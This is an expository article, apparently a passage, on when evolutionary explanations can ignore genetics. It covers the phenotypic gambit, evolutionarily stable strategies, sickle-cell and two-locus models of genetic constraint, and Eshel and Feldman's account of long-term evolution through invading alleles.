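# Long-Term Evolution and the Streetcar Theory: When Can Genetics Be Ignored?

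## The phenotypic gambit and the genetics it leaves out

The streetcar theory of evolution is an argument in theoretical biology about when researchers can leave genes out of an evolutionary explanation. It starts from the distinction between an organism's phenotype (its observable traits and behaviour) and its genotype (the genes it carries). An animal feeds, mates or starves because of its phenotype, but it passes genes to its offspring.

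Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits animals to their surroundings, mostly reason about phenotypes alone. To predict how long a male fly will guard his mate against rivals, a behavioural ecologist lists the possible guarding times, estimates how many offspring each would bring, and expects flies in the field to use something close to the best one. Population geneticists, who track how the frequencies of gene variants change over generations, object that a fly inherits genes rather than a guarding time. Reproduction reshuffles those genes every generation, and there is no obvious guarantee that the population will ever consist of flies with the best guarding time.

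In *Fitness maximization*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch contrasts two sides of an old disagreement. A standard textbook of behavioural ecology states that "individuals should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness", whereas the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards found hill-climbing metaphors "too crude" for the complexities of inheritance. Both sides accept natural selection but differ over what it can achieve, given the way organisms reproduce.

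### What a parent passes on

A gene's position in the genome is its locus, and the variants that occur there are called alleles. Most familiar animals are diploid, meaning they carry two copies of each locus, one from each parent. An individual with two identical alleles at a locus is a homozygote, and one with two different alleles is a heterozygote. Haploid organisms carry only one copy of each locus.

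A diploid parent passes on one of its two copies of each gene to each offspring, at random. Suppose the best phenotype occurs only in heterozygotes, which have one copy of allele A and one of allele B, and only they breed. On average, a quarter of their offspring will be AA, half AB and a quarter BB, so half the next generation will lack the phenotype that made their parents successful. A well-known example is the sickle-cell allele, which protects against malaria in a single copy but causes severe anaemia in two.

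Having many loci causes further trouble. When a parent makes eggs or sperm, the paired chromosomes it received from its own mother and father exchange stretches of DNA. This recombination can separate alleles that worked well together. The separation matters because the effect of one gene often depends on which alleles are present at another, which geneticists call epistasis. If each gene contributed a fixed amount to the phenotype, recombination would do little harm. As Birch describes, a gene that helped a parent can be harmful in the offspring, where it is combined with different alleles.

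In the simplest models, fitness is an individual's chance of surviving to breed; more generally, it is the number of offspring an individual can expect to leave. It often depends on what others do. Where females outnumber males, for instance, the average male fathers more young than the average female bears, so parents who produce sons gain more grandchildren. The reverse is true where males outnumber females. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when the fitness of a type changes with how common the types are, as it does for most social behaviour.

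Peter Hammerstein (1996), who coined the streetcar image, wants to defend the behavioural ecologists but admits that a small genetic complication can undermine their approach. Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a climb towards a peak of average fitness. This picture works for a suitable problem with one locus but fails in a similar model with two. Hammerstein writes that the population geneticist then "loses confidence" in principles of optimisation, even though fitness in the model does not depend on frequency. Adding frequency dependence can only make the problem worse.

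### Optimality models and evolutionarily stable strategies

An optimality model has a set of feasible phenotypes, a measure of fitness and a rule connecting them. For example, an imaginary bird might lay up to nine eggs, with each additional egg lowering every chick's chance of survival by 0.1, so that a chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − n/10. The expected number of survivors is n(1 − n/10). Four eggs give 2.4, five give 2.5 and six give 2.4 again, so the model predicts a clutch of five without referring to genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, such models treat natural selection as the only important influence on the trait, and the outcome as the best available within the constraints the modeller has included. If birds in the field lay four, a committed adaptationist looks for a disadvantage of larger clutches that the model left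 out. A pluralist, who gives history and genetic constraint a larger share in evolution, may take the mismatch as evidence that something other than selection is at work.

This bird's best clutch does not depend on what other birds lay. When a phenotype's success depends on what others do, there is no single best phenotype, and the modeller needs game theory. Its basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which no available phenotype does better than the ones present in the population, given what the others do.

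Nash equilibrium is too weak a condition for evolutionary stability, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows why. Individuals meet in pairs and play one of two strategies. Two players of the first strategy get 2 each, and every other pairing gives both players 1. A population that plays only the second strategy is at a Nash equilibrium, because a lone mutant playing the first earns 1 like everyone else. For the same reason, selection does not remove the mutant. Once chance has produced a few more mutants, they begin to meet one another, earn 2 from those meetings, and take over.

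John Maynard Smith and George Price closed this gap in 1973, in a paper on animal fighting, with the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS): a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Write w(S, M) for the fitness of an individual that plays S against an opponent that plays M. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative M, one of the following holds:

1. w(S, S) > w(M, S), or
2. w(S, S) = w(M, S) and w(S, M) > w(M, M).

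Mutants are rare, so nearly all encounters are with S, and under the first condition the mutant does worse than S in them. The second condition applies when the mutant does equally well against S. The occasional encounters with other mutants then decide the outcome, so S must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind. The second strategy in the example above ties and then fails this condition, because it earns 1 against the mutant while the mutant earns 2 against its own kind. Every ESS is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not ESSs.

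### The Hawk–Dove game

The 1973 paper contained a computer simulation of five fighting strategies over many moves. The one-move game that became the standard example is a later simplification, which Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, dates to 1976. Two animals want the same resource. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove displays, but retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. Let the prize add 2 to fitness and an injury subtract 4. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves share it.

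| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is stable. A single Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the others earn 1, and a single Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the others earn −1. If a fraction p of opponents play Hawk, a Hawk's average payoff is −p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 3p, and a Dove's is 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 0.5, where both tactics earn 0.5. Hawks do better and increase when p is below 0.5, and Doves do when it is above. In general, the equilibrium frequency of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, provided that the cost is greater than the value.

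The strategy "play Hawk half the time" is an ESS. Every alternative earns exactly 0.5 against it, so the first condition fails and the tie-break decides. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q, the incumbent earns 1.5 − 2q, while the mutant earns 1 − 2q² against its own kind. The difference is 2(q − 0.5)², which is positive for every q other than 0.5, so the incumbent always wins the tie-break.

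In a population of Doves everybody would earn 1, twice what anybody earns at the ESS. Selection still moves the population away from that state, because a Hawk among Doves earns more than a Dove does. So when behavioural ecologists call an ESS the "best" phenotype, they mean best for an individual, given what the others do. Under frequency dependence, selection can lower the population's average fitness.

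The number 0.5 is also ambiguous. Each animal might play Hawk in half of its contests, or half the animals might be lifelong Hawks and the other half lifelong Doves. According to Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, early workers were unclear which of these a mixed ESS described. The payoffs are the same either way, but the genetics are very different, because a population of lifelong Hawks and Doves needs alleles arranged so that they keep producing both types in equal numbers. And if every genotype in a population plays Hawk more than half the time, reshuffling the existing alleles cannot bring the average down to one half.

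### Grafen's bet

In 1984, Alan Grafen named the practice of ignoring these genetic details the phenotypic gambit. In the wording that Grodwohl and Parker quote, a researcher who takes the gambit studies strategies "as if there were a haploid locus", with a separate allele for each strategy. The researcher also assumes that the payoffs give the number of offspring each allele leaves, and that mutation occurs often enough for every strategy to have a chance to invade. Nobody believes that fighting behaviour has such a simple genetic basis, but the researcher bets that the answer will be right anyway. Birch, in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, stresses that a gambit is literally "an opening bet", which a player may lose.

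Suppose that Hawks and Doves differ by one allele at a haploid locus, that each parent produces exact copies of itself, and that everyone has a baseline fitness of 2 before any contest. If 20% of the population are Hawks, a Hawk's fitness is 2 + 1.4 = 3.4, a Dove's is 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, and the population average is 2.92. The Hawks' share in the next generation is their present share multiplied by their fitness relative to the average, 0.2 × 3.4/2.92, or about 23%. Over many generations, the share climbs to one half. The frequency of a phenotype here is the same as the frequency of its allele, so anything that increases one increases the other. Van Cleve finds it unsurprising that ESS models and genetic models agree in this case, since selection is the only force at work. With two parents and two copies of each gene, the calculation no longer works because the offspring of a Hawk need not be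 a Hawk.

Researchers rely on the phenotypic gambit mainly because they have few alternatives. The genetics of most behaviour is unknown, and in the 1970s and 1980s it looked likely to stay that way. "We are never going to know the detailed genetics of animal behaviour", Maynard Smith wrote in 1985 to the geneticist Bengt Bengtsson, in a letter that Grodwohl and Parker found in his papers. He added that if biologists had to know a trait's full genetic basis before discussing it, they would also have to give up functional morphology and most of physiology. He conceded that the method was "a bit hand-waving" but thought it the best available. Osinga and Marshall describe the dilemma as one of modelling, in which biologists presume that complicated phenotypes depend on many loci but the gambit treats them as if a single haploid locus controlled them. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research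 in behavioral ecology* argues for more genetics in the field, but grants that one can measure the costs and benefits of a behaviour without any genetics.

Grafen's study of golden digger wasps, published with Jane Brockmann and Richard Dawkins in 1979, shows what the method can do. Females usually dig and stock a burrow alone, but sometimes two share one, and only one of them lays an egg there. Brockmann first thought that founding a burrow and joining another wasp's were two strategies in balance. If so, they should do equally well, as Hawk and Dove do at the ESS, but founders did about twice as well as joiners. The team then tried a model in which a wasp entering a burrow cannot tell whether another female is using it, so that sharing is an unlucky accident. This model fitted the wasps of New Hampshire but not those of Michigan, where the researchers guessed that immigrants were bringing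 in genes from populations with different conditions. They could therefore explain the first population without genetics, but turned to genetics to explain why the prediction failed in the second. Hammerstein and Susan Riechert had a similar result with a desert spider, whose contests over territory matched the predictions in dry grassland but not beside rivers. In their case, later work did find heavy gene flow into the riverside population.

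Geneticists were not convinced. Bryan Clarke, who had helped develop the theory of frequency-dependent selection, asked Parker why anyone needed the ESS when that theory already existed. Richard Lewontin objected more fundamentally that an optimality argument identifies the best state without showing that a population will reach it, and that a match between prediction and observation may be a coincidence. Parker, who was not neutral because he had helped found the field, replied that both sides simplify. In his view, game theorists gave up genetic rigour so they could handle rich sets of strategies, while geneticists kept the rigour but could handle too few strategies to be of much use to someone studying real animals.

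Work on the sex ratio encouraged both sides. In the 1970s Eric Charnov and Jim Bull simulated mutations that alter how sex is determined. The genotype frequencies shifted for perhaps six generations and then stopped at values that depended on where they had started. This baffled Charnov and Bull until they noticed that every resting point had equal numbers of males and females. The sex ratio was predictable even though the genotype frequencies were not. But this result depends on the genetic system, and sex-linked genes, for example, can shift the stable ratio. When the mathematician Ilan Eshel, visiting Lewontin's laboratory at Harvard in 1975–76, tried to give equal investment in sons and daughters an exact genetic basis, Lewontin reported that the ESS results "rarely" matched stable equilibria of the genetic models.

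Eshel later supplied the most influential reply. He came to think that genetic and phenotypic models describe evolution on different timescales. A population can settle at a poor phenotype because its existing alleles allow nothing better, but new mutations keep arising, and one of them may upset the equilibrium and set the population evolving again. Eshel and Marcus Feldman worked out in 1984 when a new allele can spread in a population at such an equilibrium, and Uri Liberman extended the analysis in 1988. Hammerstein and the economist Reinhard Selten took up the question in a 1994 handbook chapter. In 1996 the *Journal of Mathematical Biology* published an issue on it, in which Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops on the way to a final one. The claim common to this work is that only a population at a phenotypic optimum, or at an ESS where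 fitness depends on frequency, can resist every mutation that arises in the long run.

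## Genetic constraint: how inheritance stops a population short of the best phenotype

A genetic constraint is any feature of inheritance that keeps a population from the best phenotype available to it. The claim that such constraints are temporary matters only if they exist, and population geneticists have simple models in which they do. In the models below, selection acts without mutation, immigration or random drift, yet the population stops evolving before it reaches the best phenotype.

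### The sickle-cell equilibrium

Let A be the normal haemoglobin allele and S the sickle-cell allele. Where malaria is common, let AS individuals have fitness 1, since they are protected against malaria without having severe anaemia. AA individuals lack this protection and have fitness 1 − s. SS individuals have severe anaemia and fitness 1 − t. Let q be the frequency of S and p = 1 − q the frequency of A. If mating is random, the two alleles in a newborn are independent draws from the parents' alleles, so a fraction p² of newborns are AA, 2pq are AS and q² are SS.

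A copy of A shares its body with another A with probability p and with an S with probability q. Its average fitness is therefore p(1 − s) + q, which equals 1 − sp. By the same reasoning, a copy of S has average fitness 1 − tq. S spreads when sp is larger than tq, declines when it is smaller, and stays put when the two are equal, which happens at

q = s/(s + t).

Selection returns the population to this frequency from either side. When either allele, A or S, is rare, nearly all its copies are in healthy AS individuals, so it becomes more common.

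The mean fitness of newborns is 1 − sp² − tq². Putting in the equilibrium frequency gives 1 − st/(s + t). With the illustrative values s = 0.2 and t = 0.8, S settles at 0.2 and mean fitness at 0.84. If fitness is a chance of surviving to breed, one generation at equilibrium goes like this:

| | AA | AS | SS | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.84 |
| Survivors, who breed | 61% | 38% | 1% | 0.87 |
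| Their offspring | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.84 |

At equilibrium, selection raises mean fitness between birth and breeding, and reproduction reverses the gain. Felsenstein (2019), in *Theoretical Evolutionary Genetics*, works through a similar case away from equilibrium, in which selection raises mean fitness by 0.02 within a generation and the reshuffling of alleles removes all but about 0.0006 of that increase. For places with malaria and poor medical care, he roughly estimates the fitnesses of the sickle-cell genotypes AA, AS and SS at 0.8, 1 and 0, which gives an equilibrium frequency of about 17% for the S allele and a mean fitness of 0.833.

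The equilibrium nevertheless has the highest mean fitness that these two alleles allow under random mating. With the illustrative values, mean fitness is 0.84 − (q − 0.2)², so any frequency other than 0.2 lowers it. A population without the sickle-cell allele has a mean fitness of 0.80, and one with only that allele has 0.20. As in Wright's hill-climbing picture, the population reaches the top of its hill. But 68% of newborns still lack the best phenotype, and this percentage stays the same in every later generation.

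Suppose a colony started with only AS individuals, all with fitness 1. Half of their children would be AA or SS, and the children's mean fitness would be 0.75, lower than if the colony had never had the sickle-cell allele. Selection would then reduce the frequency of S from 50% to 40%, then to 34%, and eventually to 20%. As Birch points out, selection in this model can raise mean fitness while making the optimal phenotype rarer. Mean fitness would rise from 0.75 to 0.84 while the share of malaria-resistant newborns fell from 50% to 32%.

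In 1956 Newton Morton, James Crow and Hermann Muller gave the name segregational load to the fraction of fitness that a population loses in this way. Here it is st/(s + t), or 16%. The arrival of S raised mean fitness from 0.80 to 0.84, so Felsenstein warns against reading the load as harm. The load measures how far the population is from a state that only an asexual population, in which AS mothers had AS daughters, could reach. A mutant that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would upset the equilibrium, but the model includes only alleles already present.

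Even when a better allele is present, it may fail to spread. A third haemoglobin allele, C, also occurs in human populations, and Felsenstein reproduces estimates of the fitness of all six genotypes:

| Genotype | AA | AS | SS | AC | SC | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fitness | 0.685 | 0.763 | 0.151 | 0.679 | 0.545 | 1.000 |

On these figures, a population made up entirely of CC would have a far higher mean fitness than any other. But a rare C almost always occurs alongside an A or an S, where it does badly. At the equilibrium of A and S, a copy of C has an average fitness of about 0.66 against a population mean of 0.69, so selection removes it. Even in a population without S, selection would favour C only once its frequency passed 1.8%. A single locus can therefore hold a population back in two ways. The best phenotype may belong to a genotype that does not breed true, or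 to one that breeds true but that selection cannot establish from the population's current allele frequencies.

### Recombination and lost combinations

A second locus causes difficulties even in haploids, where segregation is not a problem. Suppose one locus has alleles A and a, and the other has alleles B and b. Types AB and ab have fitness 1, while the mismatched types Ab and aB have fitness 0.8. If the population starts as half AB and half ab, every individual initially has the highest fitness.

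These individuals then mate at random. Half the matings are between two individuals of the same type and produce only that type. The other half pair an AB with an ab. If the loci are on different chromosomes, they recombine freely, so the offspring of these mixed matings are AB, ab, Ab and aB in equal numbers. A quarter of all offspring are therefore mismatched, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. Selection removes some of the mismatched individuals, but mating produces more. Mean fitness drops to 0.93 in the next generation and levels off near 0.91.

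In this example the population can recover. If chance makes AB slightly more common than ab, then A and B each do better when paired with the other, so AB eventually takes over and mean fitness returns to 1.

Recombination can also prevent a beneficial combination of alleles from spreading while it is rare. If ab instead has fitness 1, Ab and aB have 0.9, and AB has 1.1, each new allele is harmful by itself but the two are beneficial together, as with any adaptation whose parts are useless separately. A rare AB individual almost always mates with an ab. The recombination fraction, r, is the probability that a parent's alleles at the two loci are separated when it forms eggs or sperm. It is 0 for loci whose alleles are always inherited together and 0.5 for free recombination. Selection multiplies the number of AB individuals by 1.1 each generation, and recombination multiplies it by 1 − r.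 AB increases only if 1.1(1 − r) is greater than 1, so r must be below 1/11. With free recombination, the number of AB individuals almost halves every generation, even though they are the fittest in the population. Felsenstein compares this condition to a filter that admits only those interacting adaptations whose loci lie close together. He adds that the evidence for such clustering in real genomes is "maddeningly poor".

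### Moran, Ewens and Karlin on two loci

Mathematicians had proved by 1961 that, for one locus with constant fitnesses, random mating and selection on survival alone, mean fitness never decreases, however many alleles there are. In 1964 Patrick Moran showed that this result does not extend to two loci. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists Moran's three findings: mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, a population's resting points are not generally stationary points of mean fitness, and mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

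Felsenstein gives an example of Moran's phenomenon in diploids, using a simpler fitness scheme than Moran's own. Fitness depends only on how many of the two loci are heterozygous, and individuals with exactly one heterozygous locus do worst:

| Heterozygous loci | Genotypes | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Both | AaBb | 1.1 |
| Neither | AABB, AAbb, aaBB, aabb | 1 |
| Exactly one | AABb, AaBB, Aabb, aaBb | 0.5 |

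Suppose that 45% of eggs and sperm carry AB, 45% carry ab, 5% carry Ab, and 5% carry aB. Each allele then has a frequency of one half. Only 18% of newborns are of the worst kind, and mean fitness is 0.951.

The trouble comes from the AB/ab individuals, which are among the fittest. Recombination in their bodies produces Ab and aB eggs and sperm, and when one of these meets an AB or an ab, the offspring is heterozygous at one locus only and has fitness 0.5. If r is below 0.25, selection eliminates the bad combinations fast enough to keep a lasting surplus of good ones. Above that value it does not. With r a little over a quarter, Felsenstein's figures for mean fitness run as follows:

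| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.776 | 0.775 |

At the end, half of all newborns are of the worst kind. The frequency of every allele has been one half throughout, so a map of mean fitness against allele frequencies would need two different heights, 0.951 and 0.775, at the same point. This is Moran's first finding, and it is why he rejected adaptive landscapes drawn over allele frequencies. The final state is also not a peak, because any surplus of AB and ab, or of Ab and aB, would raise mean fitness. A population of only AB would be stable with a mean fitness of 1, but this population's mean fitness moves away from 1.

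The decline requires recombination. Without it, the four combinations would behave like four alleles at a single locus, and the older theorem would apply. Felsenstein concludes more generally that if a population is at an equilibrium with all four combinations present, and recombination has shifted their frequencies from those that selection alone would produce, its mean fitness must be lower than it would be without recombination.

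Ewens (1968), in *A genetic model having complex linkage behaviour*, later analysed a two-locus model in which the position and nature of the equilibria depend on the recombination fraction in an unusual way. Pontz, Hofbauer and Bürger (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics in the two-locus two-allele model with weak selection*, describe this behaviour as a gap. A pair of equilibria is stable at recombination fractions below and above a certain interval but not within it, so moving two genes further apart can remove a stable equilibrium and moving them further still can restore it. A behavioural ecologist could not infer this from the phenotypes.

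In Birch's account, Samuel Karlin's 1975 paper on general two-locus models further strengthened Moran's case. Karlin had already worked with Marcus Feldman on a scheme in which swapping A with a and B with b at the same time leaves every fitness unchanged. Geneticists had long assumed that the alleles in this scheme must settle at equal frequencies, but in 1970 Karlin and Feldman found equilibria at which they do not. Other theorists have since found cases of this scheme with four stable equilibria at which both loci keep both alleles, so the outcome depends on where the population began. When fitnesses are less symmetrical, the population may cycle for ever. According to Felsenstein, much of the work in the late 1960s and early 1970s rested on an unstated hope that evolution maximises some quantity, even if not mean fitness, but nobody found one.

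Moran's phenomenon needs epistasis. If the fitness effects of the two loci add up, mean fitness always rises and the population approaches an equilibrium. The strength of selection also matters, and the fitness of 0.5 in the example represents very strong selection. Pontz and colleagues rely on a theorem by Thomas Nagylaki and others for cases where selection is much weaker than recombination. Associations between the loci then decay quickly, and the population climbs towards a local peak of mean fitness, much as Wright imagined. Ewens (1976), in *Remarks on the Evolutionary Effect of Natural Selection*, accepted that mean fitness may well increase in the great majority of interesting situations. Felsenstein agrees that the net effect of selection in realistic cases is usually an increase.

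Mean fitness may also be the wrong measure if the question is about phenotypes. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, studied stabilising selection, which favours an intermediate value of a trait such as body size. In his models the average trait value moves steadily towards the optimum, even though mean fitness sometimes falls. A behavioural ecologist would therefore have predicted the average correctly in these models.

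These qualifications suggest that falling fitness is an exception, but populations still need not reach the best phenotype. Under weak selection, they climb toward peaks like the one in the sickle-cell case, where fitness is as high as the existing alleles and random mating permit. There may be several such peaks. Moran had shown earlier that, with two loci and no association between them, up to three equilibria at which both loci stay variable can be stable at once.

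### Why Fisher's theorem does not help

R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, seems to contradict Moran's result. Biologists have often cited Fisher's theorem as proof that selection always increases mean fitness.

The idea is easiest to follow in an asexual population. If type i has frequency pᵢ and fitness wᵢ, and the mean fitness is W, its frequency in the next generation is pᵢwᵢ/W. The new mean fitness is therefore the sum of pᵢwᵢ²/W over all types, and subtracting the old mean leaves

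change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / W.

If half the population has fitness 1 and half has 0.8, the mean is 0.9 and the variance is 0.01. Mean fitness rises by the variance divided by the mean, 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. It cannot fall, because a variance is never negative.

Fisher's theorem is about sexual populations and uses only part of their variance in fitness, the additive genetic variance. Each allele has an average effect on the fitness of its carriers, and the additive genetic variance is the variance in fitness explained by adding up these effects. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in mean fitness "ascribable to a change in gene frequency" equals this additive variance.

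Geneticists disagreed for decades about what Fisher meant by the quoted phrase, until reconstructions by George Price in 1972, and later by Ewens and Sabin Lessard, showed that the theorem is correct on one reading. As Birch explains, Fisher's quantity is the change in mean fitness that would follow if selection changed the frequencies of alleles but their average effects stayed the same. Usually the average effects change too. The sickle-cell allele S, for example, raises fitness on average when it is rare and lowers it when it is common, because its frequency determines how often it is paired with another S. The total change in mean fitness includes the consequences of these shifts, and the theorem puts no lower limit on that total.

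Both earlier examples show the gap. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, individuals differ greatly in fitness, but copies of A and S are equally fit on average, so the additive variance and Fisher's rate of increase are both zero. The population stays where it is, with two thirds of newborns short of the best phenotype. In Felsenstein's two-locus case, the allele frequencies do not change and the additive variance is again zero, so the change that the theorem covers is zero, yet mean fitness drops from 0.951 to 0.885 in one generation. The theorem holds in both cases. It describes how much of the variation in fitness selection can use at a given moment, and a population can run out of usable variation far from the optimum. Birch notes that Fisher never regarded the theorem as a principle of maximisation.

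### Frequency dependence

In all the models so far, each genotype has a fixed fitness. When fitness is frequency-dependent, mean fitness can fall even with one locus and asexual reproduction, because selection favours an allele whose carriers do better than average now, although its spread may later lower everyone's fitness.

The Hawk–Dove game has this property. When a fraction p of the population play Hawk, the average payoff is 1 − 2p², which falls as p rises from 0 to 1. The stable point, p = 0.5, is partway down that slope. Birch cites a worse case, published by Sacks in 1967, in which frequency-dependent selection brings a population to a stable equilibrium where its mean fitness is at a minimum.

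Inheritance can keep a population away from its evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Suppose that the ESS is to play Hawk 50% of the time, and that a single locus with alleles D and E affects fighting. Both homozygotes always play Dove, and DE heterozygotes play Hawk 60% of the time. Under random mating, at most half the animals are heterozygotes, so the population can play Hawk at most 30% of the time. Because this is below the ESS, Hawk always does better than Dove and heterozygotes are always the fittest. Selection therefore brings both alleles to a frequency of one half and keeps them there.

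At that point a Hawk earns 1.1 on average and a Dove earns 0.7. Every animal would gain by playing Hawk more often, but no mix of the two alleles can bring the population to the ESS. The average payoff is 0.82, compared with 0.5 at the ESS, so the constraint leaves the animals better off as a group than they would be at the optimum a behavioural ecologist would have predicted.

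## Short-term and long-term evolution

Selection can only change the frequencies of alleles already in a population, so the sickle-cell population stays at a mean fitness of 0.84, with allele S at 20%. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman asked whether such an equilibrium would last if new alleles kept arriving.

Their answer depends on separating two timescales. *Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection*, their chapter in a 2001 book, defines short-term evolution as change in the relative frequencies of a "finite, fixed set of genotypes". The set may include genotypes that mutation produces from a limited list of alleles. If A occasionally mutates to S in a population that already has both, evolution is still short-term, because no new allele enters. Long-term evolution involves alleles from outside the set. In *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a review of the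 book, the philosopher Roberta Millstein quotes their description of long-term evolution as a process of "trial and error".

In long-term evolution, a population settles at a short-term equilibrium, and then mutants appear. Most of them die out. Eventually one spreads, the frequencies of the other alleles shift in response, and the population settles at a new short-term equilibrium, where it stays until another mutant spreads. Van Cleve points out that this requires mutations to be rare enough for each new allele to die out or reach an equilibrium before the next one arrives. How rare they must be depends on population size and the strength of selection.

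*Building a synthetic basis for kin selection and evolutionary game theory* (Van Cleve, 2020) describes a stricter version of long-term evolution that some theorists use. In this version, at most one mutant is present at a time, and it either replaces the existing allele completely or disappears. This simplifies the mathematics but excludes populations in which selection maintains several alleles, as it does in some immune-system genes of primates. Eshel and Feldman's version allows such populations, so it can start from the sickle-cell equilibrium, where two alleles persist.

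*Game changing mutation* makes the same distinction in a recent model of sexual populations. Each set of available alleles defines a game, and the population settles close to a single genotype that is a Nash equilibrium of that game. Rare mutations to alleles already in the set disturb the genotype frequencies slightly, and the population returns to the same equilibrium. New alleles arrive at random times and change the game, so the old genotype may no longer be an equilibrium.

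### Internal and external stability

An equilibrium is internally stable if selection restores it after a small change in the frequencies of the alleles already present. It is externally stable if it also resists invasion by alleles from outside that set. The sickle-cell equilibrium is internally stable, since selection returns S to 20% from either side. It might still be vulnerable to a new allele, which would produce genotypes that the original calculation did not include.

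Internal stability is sometimes enough to keep a population at the ESS. As Van Cleve recounts, Eshel and Sabin Lessard studied randomly mating populations in which one locus controls the choice between two behaviours. If some mixture of the existing alleles produces the ESS, selection maintains it. The same holds for several loci if their effects on behaviour are additive. If no mixture of the existing alleles produces the ESS, the population needs a new allele to reach it. In the Hawk–Dove example with alleles D and E, the population cannot play Hawk more than 30% of the time, short of the ESS of 50%.

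### When a rare allele spreads

Suppose that a population is at an internally stable equilibrium with mean fitness W, and that a new allele N appears at a very low frequency ε. With random mating, almost every copy of N shares a body with one of the older alleles. Individuals with two copies are so rare that their fitness has practically no effect yet. Let w be the average fitness of N's carriers, weighting each possible partner allele by its frequency. In the next generation the frequency of N is

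ε × w/W.

N therefore spreads if its carriers' average fitness exceeds the population mean, and dies out if it falls below the mean. Biologists call the growth factor w/W the allele's invasion fitness and often write it as λ. At the equilibrium, every older allele has an average fitness of exactly W, since otherwise the frequencies would be changing, so N must have a higher average fitness than the older alleles to spread.

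Let N be a third haemoglobin allele whose carriers all have fitness 1, whether they are AN, SN or NN. Its invasion fitness is 1/0.84, or about 1.19, so its frequency grows by about 19% per generation while it is rare. The sickle-cell equilibrium is therefore not externally stable, although it is internally stable. Van Cleve uses the same kind of allele to explain the difference between internal and external stability.

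N keeps spreading until it has replaced the other two. A and S decline in step and stay in a ratio of four to one, so if m is their combined frequency, mean fitness is 1 − 0.16m². Starting from one copy in 10,000, the invasion proceeds as follows:

| Frequency of N | 0.01% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation (approximate) | 0 | 59 | 120 | 700 |
| Mean fitness | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

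The last part of N's spread takes longest because most of the remaining copies of A and S are in healthy AN and SN individuals, where selection cannot act against them. With human generations of 25 years, N would need about 3,000 years to reach 90% and more than 17,000 to reach 99%. Other mutations would have to be very rare for none to appear in that time.

An allele can invade even if none of its carriers has the best phenotype. If AN individuals had fitness 0.87 and SN individuals 0.8, N's carriers would average 0.856 and N would spread. The haemoglobin allele C cannot invade, because its carriers average less than the population mean while it is rare.

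A successful invasion may also introduce a new constraint. Suppose that AN and SN individuals have fitness 1 but NN individuals die before breeding. The invasion fitness of N is still 1.19, because NN individuals hardly occur while N is rare. As N becomes more common, their deaths stop its spread at a frequency of about 14%. All three alleles then persist, mean fitness rises only to 0.86, and 52% of newborns still lack the best phenotype. As before, this equilibrium is internally stable, but an allele whose carriers all had fitness 1 could invade it.

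The same calculation works when fitness is frequency-dependent, as long as W and w are taken at the equilibrium. In the population with alleles D and E, which plays Hawk 30% of the time, a Hawk earns 1.1 on average, a Dove earns 0.7 and the average animal earns 0.82. If every animal has a baseline fitness of 2 and a new allele F makes all its carriers play Hawk, the invasion fitness of F is 3.1/2.82, or about 1.10. An allele whose carriers play Hawk 40% of the time also spreads, by 1.4% a generation, but one whose carriers play Hawk 20% of the time dies out.

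As F spreads, the population plays Hawk more often and the advantage of Hawks shrinks. It disappears when the population plays Hawk 50% of the time, which happens when F has a frequency of about 15%. This is the average behaviour that a behavioural ecologist would have predicted, but it is produced by three alleles and a mixture of genotypes that nobody could have predicted from the payoffs. Removing the constraint lowers the average payoff from 0.82 to 0.5, whereas removing it in the sickle-cell model raised mean fitness.

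### Two loci

The difficult case was two loci, where Moran had shown that selection and recombination can together lower mean fitness. Eshel and Feldman addressed this case in their 1984 paper. With two loci, the fate of a new allele depends on which alleles it occurs with at the other locus, and recombination keeps changing these combinations.

Consider again the sickle-cell population at its equilibrium, and a new allele M at a different locus. M gives AA individuals some protection against malaria, raising their fitness from 0.8 to 0.9, but it interferes with the protection AS individuals already have, lowering their fitness from 1 to 0.7. The fitness of SS individuals stays at 0.2. An M inherited in the same egg or sperm as A is paired with another A with probability 0.8 and with an S with probability 0.2, so its average fitness is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. An M inherited with S has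 an average fitness of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

Whether M spreads depends on how often it travels with each. After a few generations the proportions settle, and from then on the number of copies of M changes by a constant factor:

| | M very close to the haemoglobin gene, next to A | M on another chromosome |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of M that travel with A | almost all | 88% |
| Copies of M that travel with S | almost none | 12% |
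| Average fitness of carriers | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Invasion fitness | 1.02 | 0.99 |

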